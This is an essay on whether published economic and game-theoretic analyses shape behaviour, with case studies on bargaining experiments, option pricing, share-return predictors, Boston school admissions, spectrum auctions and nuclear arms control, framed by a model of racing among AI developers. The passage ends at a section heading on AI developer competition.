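A published analysis gives players the reasoning behind a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself. In 2002, Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and two colleagues tested what happens when players learn the reasoning. Two players bargained over $5 for up to three rounds. If the second player rejected the first player's offer, the amount shrank to $2.50 and the second player made an offer. If the first player rejected that, the amount shrank to $1.25 and the first player made the last offer.

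The equilibrium comes from backward induction, which starts with the last round. In that round, the first player can keep almost all of the $1.25, because the second player gets nothing by refusing. In the second round, the second player must therefore offer about $1.25 and can keep the other $1.25. So in the first round an offer of about $1.25 should be enough, which leaves the first player with $3.75.

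Players offered an average of $2.11 to other people, $1.84 to computers they knew would play the equilibrium, and $1.22 to the same computers after being taught backward induction. Fairness cannot explain the drop after instruction, because the opponents were already computers. Most of these players had not worked out the equilibrium before they were taught. Instruction brought offers down to the equilibrium level, but in a setting where players could be sure their opponent would play the equilibrium. People bargaining with each other usually cannot be sure of that.

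A dominant strategy should be easier to teach, because it does not depend on what others do, and a player who trusts the advice does not need to know whether anyone else has read it. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who values a painting at $100 does best to bid $100. If she bids $120 and the next bid is $110, she wins but loses $10. If she bids $80 and the next bid is $90, she misses a gain of $10. Bidders in laboratories often fail to see this. Takehito Masuda and colleagues reported in 2022 that advising bidders to bid their true value made truthful bids more common.

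People who know a theory well may also choose not to follow it. Tilman Becker, Michael Carter and Jörg Naeve showed this in 2005 by inviting members of the Game Theory Society to play the traveler's dilemma. Two players each name a number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both receive that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. If one names 100, the other does better with 99, and the same reasoning leads from 99 to 98 and so on down to 2, the only Nash equilibrium.

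Of the 51 game theorists who took part, only three chose 2, and most picked numbers close to 100. Against someone who names 97, a player gets 4 points by naming 2 and 98 by naming 96. The game theorists already understood the equilibrium, but they presumably expected the others to ignore it, and they were right. In the auction, learning the theory is enough to show a player her best action, but in the traveler's dilemma she would also have to believe that others will act on it.

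### Exposure to economics

Economics students spend years studying models in which people pursue their own interests. If this made them more selfish, the models would become more accurate because people had studied them. Lowe (2018), in *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science*, traces this idea to experiments that Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported in 1981. Participants could keep their resources or contribute them to a public good. Strict free-riding theory predicted that nobody would contribute anything. Most groups contributed an average of 40 to 60 per cent of their resources, but economics graduate students contributed only about 20 per cent.

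Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found a similar gap in 1993 with a prisoner's dilemma played for money. Economics majors defected about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 39 per cent for other students. Neither comparison shows that studying economics caused the difference, because more selfish people may be more likely to study it. Lowe cites two studies that support this explanation (Carter and Irons; Frank and Schulze) and two that support an effect of studying economics, including the one by Frank, Gilovich and Regan.

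Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton favoured the learning explanation in a 2005 article. They argued that economics training strengthens the belief that self-interest is common and appropriate, and that people then act on this belief. But they acknowledged that none of the studies they relied on had tested whether training changes behaviour through this belief.

Researchers can measure the same students before and after an economics course and compare the change with that among students who took something else. This helps separate the effect of the course from any selfishness the students arrived with. Daniele Girardi and colleagues did this with several intermediate microeconomics courses and found no discernible effect on students' self-interest or on how self-interested they thought other people were. This doesn't rule out an effect of longer training, but it weakens the claim that a semester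 of economic theory makes people behave as the theory assumes.

Even if training did cause the gap that Marwell and Ames found, it would not have made the prediction true. Lowe imagines an experiment in which one group hears that nobody will contribute and gives 20 per cent, while another hears nothing and gives 50 per cent. The forecast of zero is false for both groups, but hearing it moved contributions much closer to zero. A definition of self-fulfilling science based only on whether a prediction came true, or became more likely to, would miss most of this change. For a forecast about AI developers, it would likewise be better to measure how much publication changed the speed of development than only whether they raced.

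### From a recommendation to a contested paper

Random assignment lets an experimenter attribute a difference in play to what the players were told. The experiments on recommendations therefore show that advice alone can lead players to a particular equilibrium, sometimes a bad one, but that it has much less effect when following it would go against their own interests. These findings are evidence against the claims that publishing a recommendation never matters and that people will follow any recommendation backed by a proof.

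Readers of a published model have a problem that the students did not have, because they must first decide whether the payoffs are right. Suppose A has read a paper that describes its rivalry with B as a stag hunt, and thinks the paper is right with probability *m*. Otherwise, A believes, the game is the prisoner's dilemma described at the start. Racing alone is then worth 3*m* + 5(1 − *m*) to A on average. If *q* is the probability that B will pace, pacing is A's best choice only when

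*q* ≥ 2 / (2*m* + 1).

If A is sure of the model, it needs to think B will pace with probability at least two thirds, as before. If A gives the model a 75 per cent chance of being right, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. At 50 per cent, A would have to be certain that B will pace, and below that no level of confidence in B is enough. B's doubts about the paper also make B less likely to pace, which lowers *q*. An experiment with an agreed payoff table leaves out both effects, so it probably overstates how many readers would follow a disputed paper.

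Players may also obey an experimenter out of politeness or respect. Duffy and Feltovich acknowledged that even the word "recommendations" might have encouraged obedience. They also tested recommendations that did not form an equilibrium, and few players followed them. This is a partial check, since players who obeyed out of politeness should have followed those too. Kuang and colleagues gave players more assurance than most economists can, telling them that both would see the same advice and that following it could help them match. Readers of a journal article may not know whether the other players have seen it, and may have read another article that recommends the opposite.

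The difference between students and companies is harder to interpret. Duffy and Feltovich's participants earned about $15 on average and played against changing, anonymous opponents. A company has more money at stake and more time to study the model, and it may know its rival well. It could understand an equilibrium better than the students did and still reject it, as the game theorists did in the traveler's dilemma. In a closer test of a contested paper, players would see two different payoff tables, an adviser would vouch for one, and the players would judge which was real.

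## Financial markets before and after publication

Financial professionals read academic research and trade on it, with far more at stake than students in a laboratory, and researchers can compare prices before and after publication. Publication seems to have had opposite effects in two sets of market data. After economists published a formula for valuing stock options in 1973, option prices in Chicago moved towards the values it gave. But the profits from published methods of predicting which shares would do best shrank after publication.

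Only the option formula is close to an equilibrium analysis. It rests on the no-arbitrage argument that prices cannot be stable while someone can make a guaranteed profit without investing any money of her own. This resembles Nash's condition that no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. Many of the share predictors are only statistical patterns in past prices and company accounts, so they show how traders react to published research in general.

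### How the formula works

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, until a certain date. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 in a month, and that borrowing is free. An option to buy it for $100 at that time will be worth either $20 or nothing. A trader who sells one option and buys two thirds of a share will have $60 in either case. If the share rises, she has $80 in shares and owes $20 on the option. If it falls, she has $60 in shares and owes nothing. Because borrowing is free, a guaranteed $60 in a month should cost $60 today. Two thirds of a share costs $66.67, so the option should sell for $6.67.

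If the option sells for $8 instead, she pays only $58.67 for a certain $60. Traders will sell options until the price falls. If the option sells for $5, the opposite trade earns a certain $1.67, so traders will buy options. The probability that the share will rise does not affect the answer. MacKenzie (2003) recounts in *An Equation and Its Worlds* that earlier formulas needed quantities economists could not reliably estimate, such as the share's expected return or investors' attitudes to risk.

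Real share prices can move at any moment, so the trader has to keep adjusting how many shares she holds. Robert Merton showed that if she could do this continuously and without cost, she would remove all the risk. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes used essentially his argument in their 1973 paper, which gives the value of a call option as

*w* = *x*N(*d*₁) − *c*e^(−*rT*)N(*d*₂),

where *d*₁ = [ln(*x*/*c*) + (*r* + *σ*²/2)*T*] / (*σ*√*T*) and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − *σ*√*T*.

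Here *x* is the share price, *c* the strike price, *T* the time left in years and *r* the interest rate on a riskless loan. N(*d*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *d*, and *σ* is the share's volatility, a measure of how much its price varies over a year.

Volatility is the only input that a trader cannot look up. If the share price and the strike price are both $100, the option has three months left and the interest rate is zero, the formula gives a price of $3.99 for a volatility of 20 per cent and $5.98 for 30 per cent. Traders can also use the formula in reverse. If the option sells for $5.98, its "implied volatility" is 30 per cent. Options on the same share that expire on the same day should have the same implied volatility at every strike price, and this became the main test of the model.

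### Option prices in Chicago

When Black and Scholes compared their formula with a New York broker's records, it fitted only approximately, and option sellers generally got higher prices than it implied. Scholes's student Dan Galai found that prices on the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which opened in 1973, were at first even further from the model. Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide* quotes a rough estimate that options were "30-40 percent overvalued". By the second half of the 1970s, according to MacKenzie, the discrepancies in Chicago were too small to matter economically.

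The description that Athenarium quotes comes from *Constructing a market, performing theory*, a history of the exchange by MacKenzie and Millo (2003). They argue that the model succeeded because traders used it to find profitable trades and markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it matched price patterns that already existed.

Black sold sheets of theoretical prices to traders on the exchange. They used the sheets to find pairs of options on the same share where, by the model's standard, one was expensive and the other cheap, then sold the expensive one and bought the cheap one. These trades pushed the two options' implied volatilities closer together, which helped the model pass its main test.

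The model also assumed that trading cost nothing, that investors could borrow freely at the riskless rate, and that they could sell borrowed shares without penalty. None of this was close to true in 1973. Commissions were high, and a Federal Reserve rule called Regulation T prevented investors from buying shares entirely on credit. These assumptions later became more realistic, and MacKenzie describes several ways in which the model helped:

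- It gave options trading a respectable purpose. A lawyer for the exchange recalled that he never again heard the word "gambling" used about options.
- It gave traders the confidence to sell options at lower prices, which made them a better purchase and helped the exchange grow.
- It helped professional traders escape Regulation T. They could buy shares entirely with borrowed money if their holdings stayed close to the ratio that the model recommended.

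### Did the model change prices, or did markets improve?

Prices might have moved towards the formula anyway as trading became cheaper. In the example above, a trader who sells the option at $8 makes $1.33 before costs. If the trade costs $2, she won't sell, but if it costs 50 cents, she will, and her selling pushes the price down towards the formula. MacKenzie accepts that new technology lowered trading costs, so the model can't account for all of the change.

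Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, concludes that the opening of the exchanges directly caused the boom in options trading, while advances in modelling played a supporting role. In his account, traders were valuing and hedging options before the model, which refined what they did. In an example from MacKenzie's own history, the mathematician Edward Thorp began in 1967 to use a formula almost identical to Black and Scholes's to find overpriced options to sell. He and his collaborator Sheen Kassouf regularly earned far more than the riskless rate.

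Thorp's profits suggest that a few people with the right method did not correct prices across the whole market. Publication gave many more traders the same benchmark, and the new exchange gave them somewhere to use it. Cheaper trading let them act on smaller discrepancies, but they still needed a way to judge what an option was worth.

MacKenzie argues that the formula's fit later got worse, in reply to the suggestion that the formula was simply correct and traders gradually learned to use it. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 per cent, a crash that opens MacKenzie's book on financial models, *An engine, not a camera* (2006). The formula assumes that share prices follow a log-normal distribution, in which a fall of this size is almost impossible. Jens Jackwerth and Mark Rubinstein calculated that, on this assumption, the fall in S&P 500 futures that day had a probability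 of 10⁻¹⁶⁰. Since then, options that differ only in their strike prices have had systematically different implied volatilities, which traders call the volatility skew.

The one-month example shows why the crash made traders less willing to push prices back to the model's values. Suppose the share could also fall to $60. The trader who sold an option and bought two thirds of a share would then have $40 instead of the $60 she was counting on. She paid $58.67, so her seemingly certain profit could become a loss of $18.67. She may reasonably refuse to sell the option for $8, even though the formula values it at $6.67.

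The skew also counts against the view that cheap trading was enough to make the model fit, since the fit got worse even though trading was far cheaper than in 1973. It is weaker evidence against the view that traders learn what options are really worth, because the crash may have taught them that the formula underestimated the danger. MacKenzie argues that the true distribution of price changes cannot fully explain such a large skew. He tentatively suggests that the skew also protects the options market against another crash like the one in 1987, which nearly bankrupted many of its traders.

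MacKenzie calls the idea that traders could have made any formula true by adopting it "crude" (quoted in Healy 2006, *MacKenzie's Engine*). If Black's sheets had valued the option in the example at $8, traders who believed them and bought at $7.50 would have overpaid, and anyone who understood the hedge could have sold to them at a guaranteed profit. Traders are unlikely to keep using a formula that loses them money in this way. The Chicago evidence fits the more modest conclusion that publication helped traders converge on a roughly correct price sooner than they otherwise would have. How much sooner is hard to say, because the formula was published in the same year that the exchange opened.

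### Published predictors of share returns

Researchers have published many characteristics that seem to predict which shares will do well, such as a low price relative to a company's assets or strong performance over the past year. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 of these predictors from 80 studies. For each one, they calculated the return on buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the lowest. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply.

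| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall from the original sample |
|---|---|---|
| The study's original sample | 0.582% | |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated falls differ slightly from those implied by the averages because the estimates compare each predictor with its own earlier returns.

Some fall in returns was likely even if nobody read the studies. A researcher who tests 100 worthless predictors at the usual 5 per cent significance level should expect about five to look successful by chance, and these will fail on new data. To separate this statistical bias from the effect of publication, McLean and Pontiff used the gap between the end of a study's data and its publication, which averaged 56 months. Bias should lower returns as soon as the sample ends, whereas traders can't act on a result until they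 hear of it. They therefore attribute at most 26 percentage points of the fall to bias and at least the other 32 to traders who learned from the publication. The 26 points are an upper limit because some traders may have seen the paper before it was published.

Returns might also have fallen over the years because trading became cheaper. To check this, McLean and Pontiff compared published predictors with not-yet-published ones within the same month. The estimated fall after publication was still 53 per cent. A general decline would have affected both groups, so it cannot explain this difference.

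Trading records also suggest that publication had an effect. After a predictor appeared in a journal, trading increased in the shares it identified, and short selling of the lowest-ranked shares rose relative to short selling of the highest-ranked. The predictor's returns also began to move more closely with those of other published predictors and less closely with those of predictors not yet published, as one would expect if the same investors were trading on all the published ones.

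The 26 per cent fall is harder to interpret. If bias were the cause, returns should have fallen as soon as the sample ended, but they were about as high in the next 12 months as before. McLean and Pontiff warn that estimates for such short periods are imprecise, but the delay raises the possibility that early readers caused some of the later fall. However, Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts studied 36 predictors based on company accounts and found that returns, adjusted for market risk, were about 60 per cent lower both before and after the original samples than during them. Investors in the earlier years could not have been reacting to research that did not yet exist, so bias is a more natural explanation for these predictors.

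### The same predictors outside the United States

In *Anomalies across the globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2020) tested 241 predictors in the United States and 38 other stock markets from 1980 to 2015. The table shows average monthly returns with every stock weighted equally. The ranges for other markets depend on which countries they included and how they combined them.

| Period | United States | Other markets |
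|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.74% | 0.37–0.48% |
| After the sample, before publication | 0.47% | 0.44–0.60% |
| After publication | 0.29% | 0.42–0.56% |

Jacobs and Müller estimate that returns in the United States fell by 62 per cent after publication, or 66 per cent when larger companies are given more weight. None of the other 38 markets showed a statistically reliable fall. Foreign investors could read the same journals, so publication alone was evidently not enough to reduce returns. Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to investing across borders kept traders from exploiting the patterns abroad. Using only large companies' shares and predictors that had been similarly profitable in both places, they estimated falls of 25 to 38 per cent in major foreign markets, compared with 76 to 82 per cent in the United States, though most of the foreign estimates were not statistically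 reliable.

Jacobs and Müller also use the foreign results to argue that most of the patterns were real. Most of the original studies used American data, so a pattern that appeared there by chance should not have worked in other countries in later years. But the later returns in major foreign markets were about two thirds as large as the original American ones. They conclude that traders, rather than bias, caused most of the American decline, including the part before publication.

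The table leaves room for doubt about that earlier part. Before publication, American returns fell from 0.74 to 0.47 per cent, about the foreign level, as one would expect if researchers had selected predictors that happened to do unusually well in American data. Such selection does not so easily explain the further fall after publication to 0.29 per cent, well below the foreign returns. The evidence for an effect of publication is therefore stronger than the evidence about the earlier fall.

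*Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a follow-up study from the asset manager CFM, is also consistent with both causes. It measures how much a strategy's Sharpe ratio, its return relative to its risk, falls after the original sample. The year of publication alone explains 30 per cent of the variation in this fall across predictors, and the fall is 5 percentage points larger for each later year of publication. Traders may have become quicker to act on new research, or researchers may have searched the same data so often that more of their discoveries are due to chance. The study's other important variables relate to the second explanation.

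### Why traders confirmed one prediction and weakened the other

In both cases, traders looked for profits, and their trades reduced the profits that remained. The option formula gives the price at which no easy profit is left. Traders sell when the market price is above that price and buy when it is below, which pushes the market price towards the formula. Once it gets there, they have no reason to move it away.

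Traders can use a published predictor of share returns to find remaining profits. Suppose a neglected share costs $100 and investors can expect it to be worth $110 in a year, while similar shares return 5 per cent. If a researcher reports that neglected shares return 10 per cent, traders buy them until the price reaches about $104.76, where the expected return is also 5 per cent. The researcher may have described past returns correctly, but the pattern disappears because traders believed her and bought the shares.

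When funds trade on a published pattern, they can eliminate it. The published forecast then fails, but the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know, becomes more accurate. CFA Institute's *Do Economists Make Markets?* mentions this kind of trading as a possible case of performativity.

Traders do not remove every pattern completely, because exploiting one is costly and risky. McLean and Pontiff found that published predictors kept higher returns when they relied on shares that were hard to trade or whose prices moved unpredictably. If a strategy costs 0.25 per cent a month to carry out, including compensation for its risk, traders will stop once its return falls to that level. A researcher who understood these costs could correctly forecast a return of 0.25 per cent after publication, rather than the 0.58 per cent that past data would suggest.

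## School admissions, spectrum auctions and nuclear strategy

Traders respond to published research by changing what they buy and sell, but officials can respond by changing the rules. A city redesigns its school admissions perhaps once in a decade, so researchers have far fewer cases to compare than in financial markets, where they have thousands of prices. They rely on memos, hearings and the recollections of people who took part.

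An official who has already decided to change a rule may quote an economist only to justify the decision. To show that an analysis influenced officials, a historian therefore needs evidence that they used it and some reason to think they would have acted differently without it.

### Why Boston's old procedure punished honesty

From 1999 to 2005, Boston asked families to rank public schools and then filled the seats in rounds. The first round considered only first choices. If too many pupils ranked a school first, the seats went to those with the highest priority, such as children who had a sibling there or lived within walking distance, and a lottery broke ties. The second round gave any remaining seats to pupils who had ranked the school second, and so on.

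Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, give an example with three pupils and three schools that have one seat each. The pupils are called Ann, Ben and Cara here, and the schools Ash, Birch and Cedar.

| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Birch | Ash | Cedar |
| Ben | Birch | Cedar | Ash |
| Cara | Ash | Birch | Cedar |

Ash gives priority to Ben, then Ann, then Cara. Birch gives priority to Cara, then Ben, then Ann. Cedar's priorities make no difference here.

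If all three rank the schools honestly, Ben beats Ann to Birch, and Cara gets Ash because nobody else ranked it first. Ann's second choice is now full, so she gets Cedar, her last choice. She would have done better to rank Ash first, because she has priority over Cara there, so honest ranking by all three is not a Nash equilibrium. But if Ann ranks Ash first while Cara stays honest, Cara loses Ash and then finds Birch full, even though she had the highest priority there.

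In 2005 Boston switched to deferred acceptance, a procedure that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley had published in 1962. Each pupil applies to her first choice, but schools assign seats only provisionally. A rejected pupil applies to the next school on her list and can displace a pupil with lower priority there. In the example, Birch holds a seat for Ben and rejects Ann. Ann then applies to Ash and displaces Cara. Cara applies to Birch and displaces Ben, who goes to Cedar.

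| Procedure and behaviour | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old procedure, all honest | Cedar (3rd choice) | Birch (1st) | Ash (1st) |
| Old procedure, Ann ranks Ash first | Ash (2nd) | Birch (1st) | Cedar (3rd) |
| Deferred acceptance, all honest | Ash (2nd) | Cedar (2nd) | Birch (2nd) |

Under deferred acceptance, a pupil no longer loses her priority at a school by ranking another school above it. Ranking schools honestly is a dominant strategy for every pupil, a property economists call strategy-proofness.

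### From a journal article to a vote

Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez analysed the old procedure and two strategy-proof alternatives in *School Choice: A Mechanism Design Approach* (2003). According to *The Boston Public School Match* (2005), by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, a *Boston Globe* reporter contacted the economists after the 2003 article appeared. The newspaper ran a story on the procedure's flaws, and two district officials invited the economists to a meeting in October 2003.

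Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues recall in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (2006) that Boston officials at first doubted that parents ranked schools strategically. The economists asked which elementary school was most popular, and the officials named the Lyndon. The economists then asked whether every nearby family ranked it first, and the officials said of course not, because you couldn't get in without priority.

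The district then gave the economists its records and asked them to prove their case. The Lyndon had 50 places in 2001–02. That year 151 pupils ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second, as one would expect if parents knew that its seats would all go in the first round. Other families did not know which schools would fill in the first round. Of the 15,135 pupils in the study, 19 per cent gave both their top choices to schools with more first-choice applicants than seats. Of these pupils, 27 per cent got none of the schools they had listed, compared with about 6.5 per cent of all pupils. Only 63 would certainly have got a listed school by deleting their second choice, but the economists could not know how many others had made worse mistakes, because the records did not contain families' true preferences.

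The School Committee began a review in December 2003. Its task force recommended the other strategy-proof procedure, top trading cycles, which in effect lets pupils swap their priorities at different schools. In May 2005 the superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended deferred acceptance instead, and the committee adopted it in July.

Payzant's memo is good evidence that the district used the analysis. In it, Payzant argued that a strategy-proof procedure "levels the playing field" for parents who do not strategise well. This argument depends on strategy-proofness, a technical concept from game theory. The theory did not settle which of the two procedures to choose. The economists had told the committee that the choice depended on whether people would mind children trading their priorities at schools. Payzant objected to top trading cycles partly because a child's priority at a sibling's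 school should perhaps not be tradable.

Boston might have dropped the old procedure anyway. One parent told a public hearing in June 2005 that they had been pushing for a method like the new one for 20 years. The district's guide advised families to consider less popular schools, so some officials evidently knew that it was risky to list schools in true order of preference. Sönmez (2024) reports in *Minimalist Market Design* that policymakers in England led a reform that also abandoned procedures of this kind. Chicago did so in 2009, after pupils had submitted their choices, because officials saw that high-scoring children were losing places due to the order in which they had listed schools.

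These cases suggest that complaints alone could have ended the old procedure, but they are weaker evidence about what would have replaced it. Sönmez knows of no school system that reported using deferred acceptance before economists began publishing on school choice. The reforms vindicated his own work, so he is not neutral, and most of the detailed history of the Boston reform comes from the economists involved. But they quote dated memos and a recording of the hearing, which other researchers can check. Parents' anger probably made reform possible, while the published analysis sped it up and supplied the new rule.

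Seattle adopted deferred acceptance in 1999, according to Sönmez, but did not explain the change properly to the public. Ranking schools honestly became every family's best strategy, but many families had no way of knowing this. In 2005 Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues still listed Seattle among the cities with the older kind of procedure, and mentioned that the local press encouraged parents to rank schools strategically. The change became widely known only in 2008, and the city went back to the old procedure within a few years.

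### When only some parents understand the game

About 180 parents belonged to the West Zone Parents Group, which met before each admissions season to discuss strategy. Its minutes from October 2003 include advice to rank an undersubscribed school first, or to rank a popular school first and a less popular one second as a safe option. Yet the group's leader opposed the reform, which would have made this advice unnecessary.

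Pathak and Sönmez explain why by dividing families into sincere ones, who always report honestly, and sophisticated ones, who play a best response. In the example, suppose Ann and Ben are sophisticated and Cara is sincere. Ben gets his first choice under the old procedure and his second under the new one, although he ranks schools honestly in both cases. He benefits under the old procedure because Cara does not realise that she must rank Birch first to use her priority there. If she learned this, she would take Birch, Ben would go to Cedar, and the result would be the same as under deferred acceptance.

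In the general model, a family that becomes sophisticated does at least as well as before, while families that were already sophisticated do no better. This holds in the equilibrium that is best for the sophisticated families. Members of a parents' group therefore have little to gain from teaching outsiders. If everyone is sophisticated, every pupil does at least as well under deferred acceptance as in any equilibrium of the old game.

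Pathak and Sönmez suggest that the group wanted to keep its advantage. But at the June 2005 hearing, its leader asked the committee for more resources "so that parents can make an informed choice". In the example, telling every parent how to play would have helped Cara as much as changing the procedure. In a real city, parents would also have had to guess each year which schools other families would rank first, a guess that deferred acceptance made unnecessary.

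The claim that sophisticated families benefit from the old procedure depends on the model. The old game can have several equilibria, and some are worse for these families than deferred acceptance. This probably mattered little in Boston, where Pathak and Sönmez used the city's data to find that the choice of equilibrium would have affected fewer than one pupil per grade on average.

Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) raise a more serious doubt in *Playing on a Level Field*. They study large markets where many pupils share the same priority, as many did in Boston, and find that either procedure can be better for many sincere pupils and for many sophisticated ones. Deferred acceptance still protects families from getting a worse school because they ranked schools honestly. But Payzant's memo does not establish that sincere families as a group got better schools as a result.

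### Who designed the spectrum auctions?

In Boston, officials approached economists who had published an analysis. In the American spectrum auctions, both the regulator and the companies it regulated asked game theorists for help from the start. Santos and Rodrigues (2009) review the history in an article on whether economics can make its own theories true.

Until 1982, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held hearings to decide who would receive licences to use radio frequencies. It then switched to lotteries, whose winners could resell licences they had never meant to use. In 1993 Congress told the FCC to design an auction of licences for personal communication services, such as mobile phones. The FCC invited game theorists to contribute, and telephone companies hired other game theorists as advisers. The auction that began in 1994 sold many licences at the same time over many rounds,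 with a separate price for each licence.

The theorists had to allow for licences whose value could depend on owning another. Suppose a national company values the licences for North and South at 12 together but only 3 each alone. If the FCC sells North first, the company might buy it for 5 and then see a rival bid 10 for South. It would have to either pay more than 10 for South, bringing its total above 12, or keep only North, which is worth less than it paid. In a simultaneous auction, it can watch both prices rise and stop bidding for both before it commits to a losing purchase.

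The FCC could also have allowed bids for combinations of licences. The national company could then have bid for the pair without the risk of winning only one, but smaller companies could have lost to it even when the licences were worth more to them. Suppose one local company values North at 7, another values South at 7, and the national company bids 12 for both. The local companies could win by bidding more than 12 between them, but each would like the other to pay most of it. If each stops at 5, their bids total 10 and the national company wins, although the licences are worth 14 to the local companies. Game theorists advised the FCC to sell the licences separately, partly to avoid this free-rider problem.

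The theorists also helped write the rules. The FCC announced the bids after every round so that companies could learn from each other's estimates, and it let them withdraw bids for a penalty. Bidders had to pay deposits linked to the number of licences they wanted. But two of the theorists, Preston McAfee and John McMillan, admitted that the sale was "more complicated than anything in auction theory" and that no theorem identified the best design. Experimental economists then turned the rules into a working electronic auction and tested it in the laboratory.

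These experiments are central to Guala's account. According to Santos and Rodrigues, he reported in 2001 that bidding patterns and price movements in the laboratory resembled those in the real auctions, and that this resemblance made the experimenters confident that the design had worked. He also argued that theory and experiments had helped show that selling items separately was better than allowing bids for combinations.

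Edward Nik-Khah disputed that game theory had dictated the auction design. He pointed out that companies used their theorists to lobby for rules that suited them, and concluded that theory could not settle which rules to use, so the companies' interests played a major role. Charles Plott, one of the consultants, acknowledged that businesses knew the rules could affect who won which licences and at what price. Guala replied in 2006 that Nik-Khah's history did not weaken the case for performativity, but conceded that their accounts were largely complementary.

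In the example of North and South, an adviser to the national company could correctly warn of the danger of winning only one licence, while an adviser to a local company could correctly warn of free riding. Each would have a valid argument for the design that helped their client. Records of what the advisers told the FCC can show who proposed which rule, but not whether a company's theorist would have recommended it without being paid. The strongest evidence that theory made a difference is that the FCC took advice from its own theorists and adopted rules that depended on their reasoning.

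Nik-Khah also argued that the auctions failed to meet the goals Congress had set. Some winners defaulted on their payments, large companies financed many of the supposedly small businesses that won licences, and ownership became concentrated. If he is right, the design had serious faults, but theorists could still have had considerable influence on it. The billions of dollars that the auctions raised don't show that the theory was correct either, since almost any auction would have raised more than a lottery. Santos and Rodrigues conclude that economists helped build this market without making any theory true.

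### Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling described how two countries could go to war even though both preferred peace. His example is a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot first because he thinks the other is about to shoot, and the other may be about to shoot only because he has the same fear.

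We can use the formula for the developers' stag hunt to calculate how sure a government must be that its rival will wait before it should wait too. The last column of the table shows the results for illustrative losses, assuming the government loses nothing if neither side attacks.

| Weapons on both sides | Loss if it strikes first | Loss if the rival strikes first | Loss if both strike | Confidence needed to wait |
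|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles exposed to attack | 20 | 100 | 60 | 67% |
| Missiles protected | 70 | 80 | 75 | 7% |
| Missiles protected, cities defended | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40% |

Suppose the missiles are exposed, and country A thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that country B has decided to attack for reasons of its own. A is then 75 per cent confident that B will wait, which is enough for A to wait too. Now suppose A also thinks that, if B has not made this decision, there is a 15 per cent chance that B will attack out of fear of A. This added risk lowers A's confidence to 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64 per cent, which is low enough that A should attack.

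If both sides protect their missiles, for instance by putting them in submarines, neither can disarm the other by striking first, so each can wait with much less confidence that the other will wait too. Schelling warned that if a country were too capable of a surprise attack, its enemy might strike first. A country could therefore be safer if its enemy's missiles were also protected.

Defences against missiles could make matters worse. In the table, they reduce a country's losses in every kind of war, but most when it strikes first, because its defences then face only the missiles its enemy has left. The confidence a country needs to wait rises from 7 to 40 per cent. Two enemies could therefore both gain by agreeing not to defend their cities.

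### Did the idea reach Moscow?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was an agreement of this kind. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only two small defended sites each. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) traces the treaty to an American "epistemic community", a network of experts who shared beliefs about the causes of nuclear war and how to prevent it. In his account, the experts worked out the theory, the American government adopted it as a basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union and became part of the treaty.

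The order of events fits this account. Schelling and others published the main arguments around 1960. At a 1967 summit, US defence secretary Robert McNamara urged Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin to limit missile defences, but Kosygin defended them. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty limiting them.

In his 1980 preface, Schelling recalled a remark by John Strachey about conflict and common interest. The remark is direct evidence that the book changed a belief held by one reader with political experience. Schelling had tried to guess which of his sophisticated ideas had impressed Strachey, and was surprised that it was such an elementary one. Strachey was no longer a minister, so the story does not show that the book changed policy.

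The preface also suggests why a historian might find little mention of game theory in government papers. A journal editor once made Schelling remove small payoff tables from an article about American and Soviet attitudes to weapons because they might intimidate readers. He thought that journals for policymakers rarely used even the simplest theory explicitly. The ideas could have spread in ordinary language, without the mathematics or his name.

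The best rival explanation is that Soviet leaders reached the same conclusion themselves, perhaps because missile defence was expensive and worked poorly. Suppose a warhead costs 1 and stopping it costs 3. If one side spends 100 on warheads, the other must spend 300 to stop them. A Soviet planner could work this out without reading any American theory. Soviet leaders may also have wanted to limit American defences, which they expected to be better than their own.

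Cost is only a partial explanation, because a government that thinks defences are a waste of money can stop building them without a treaty. It needs a treaty only if it also cares what its rival builds. Soviet leaders therefore probably saw American defences as a threat to their ability to retaliate, or at least as an advantage worth preventing. But they could have worked this out from their own military position, so their agreement with Schelling does not show that they learned it from him or his colleagues.

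Signing the ABM Treaty also does not show that either side had accepted Schelling's theory. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims for limiting weapons: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. Only stability corresponds to Schelling's argument. The essay argues that successful agreements have served several aims at once, and that the treaty's creators and supporters advanced all three. People who rejected the theory of surprise attack could therefore still support the treaty.

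In Boston, historians can follow the argument from a journal article to a newspaper, a meeting and the superintendent's memo. Similar evidence from Moscow would include internal papers in which officials cited American arguments after meeting American experts. If papers from before those meetings already made the same case, that would suggest the officials had reached it independently. Public statements are much weaker evidence, because a negotiator has good reason to use arguments the other side already accepts, whatever his own government believes.

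## Equilibrium models of competition among AI developers

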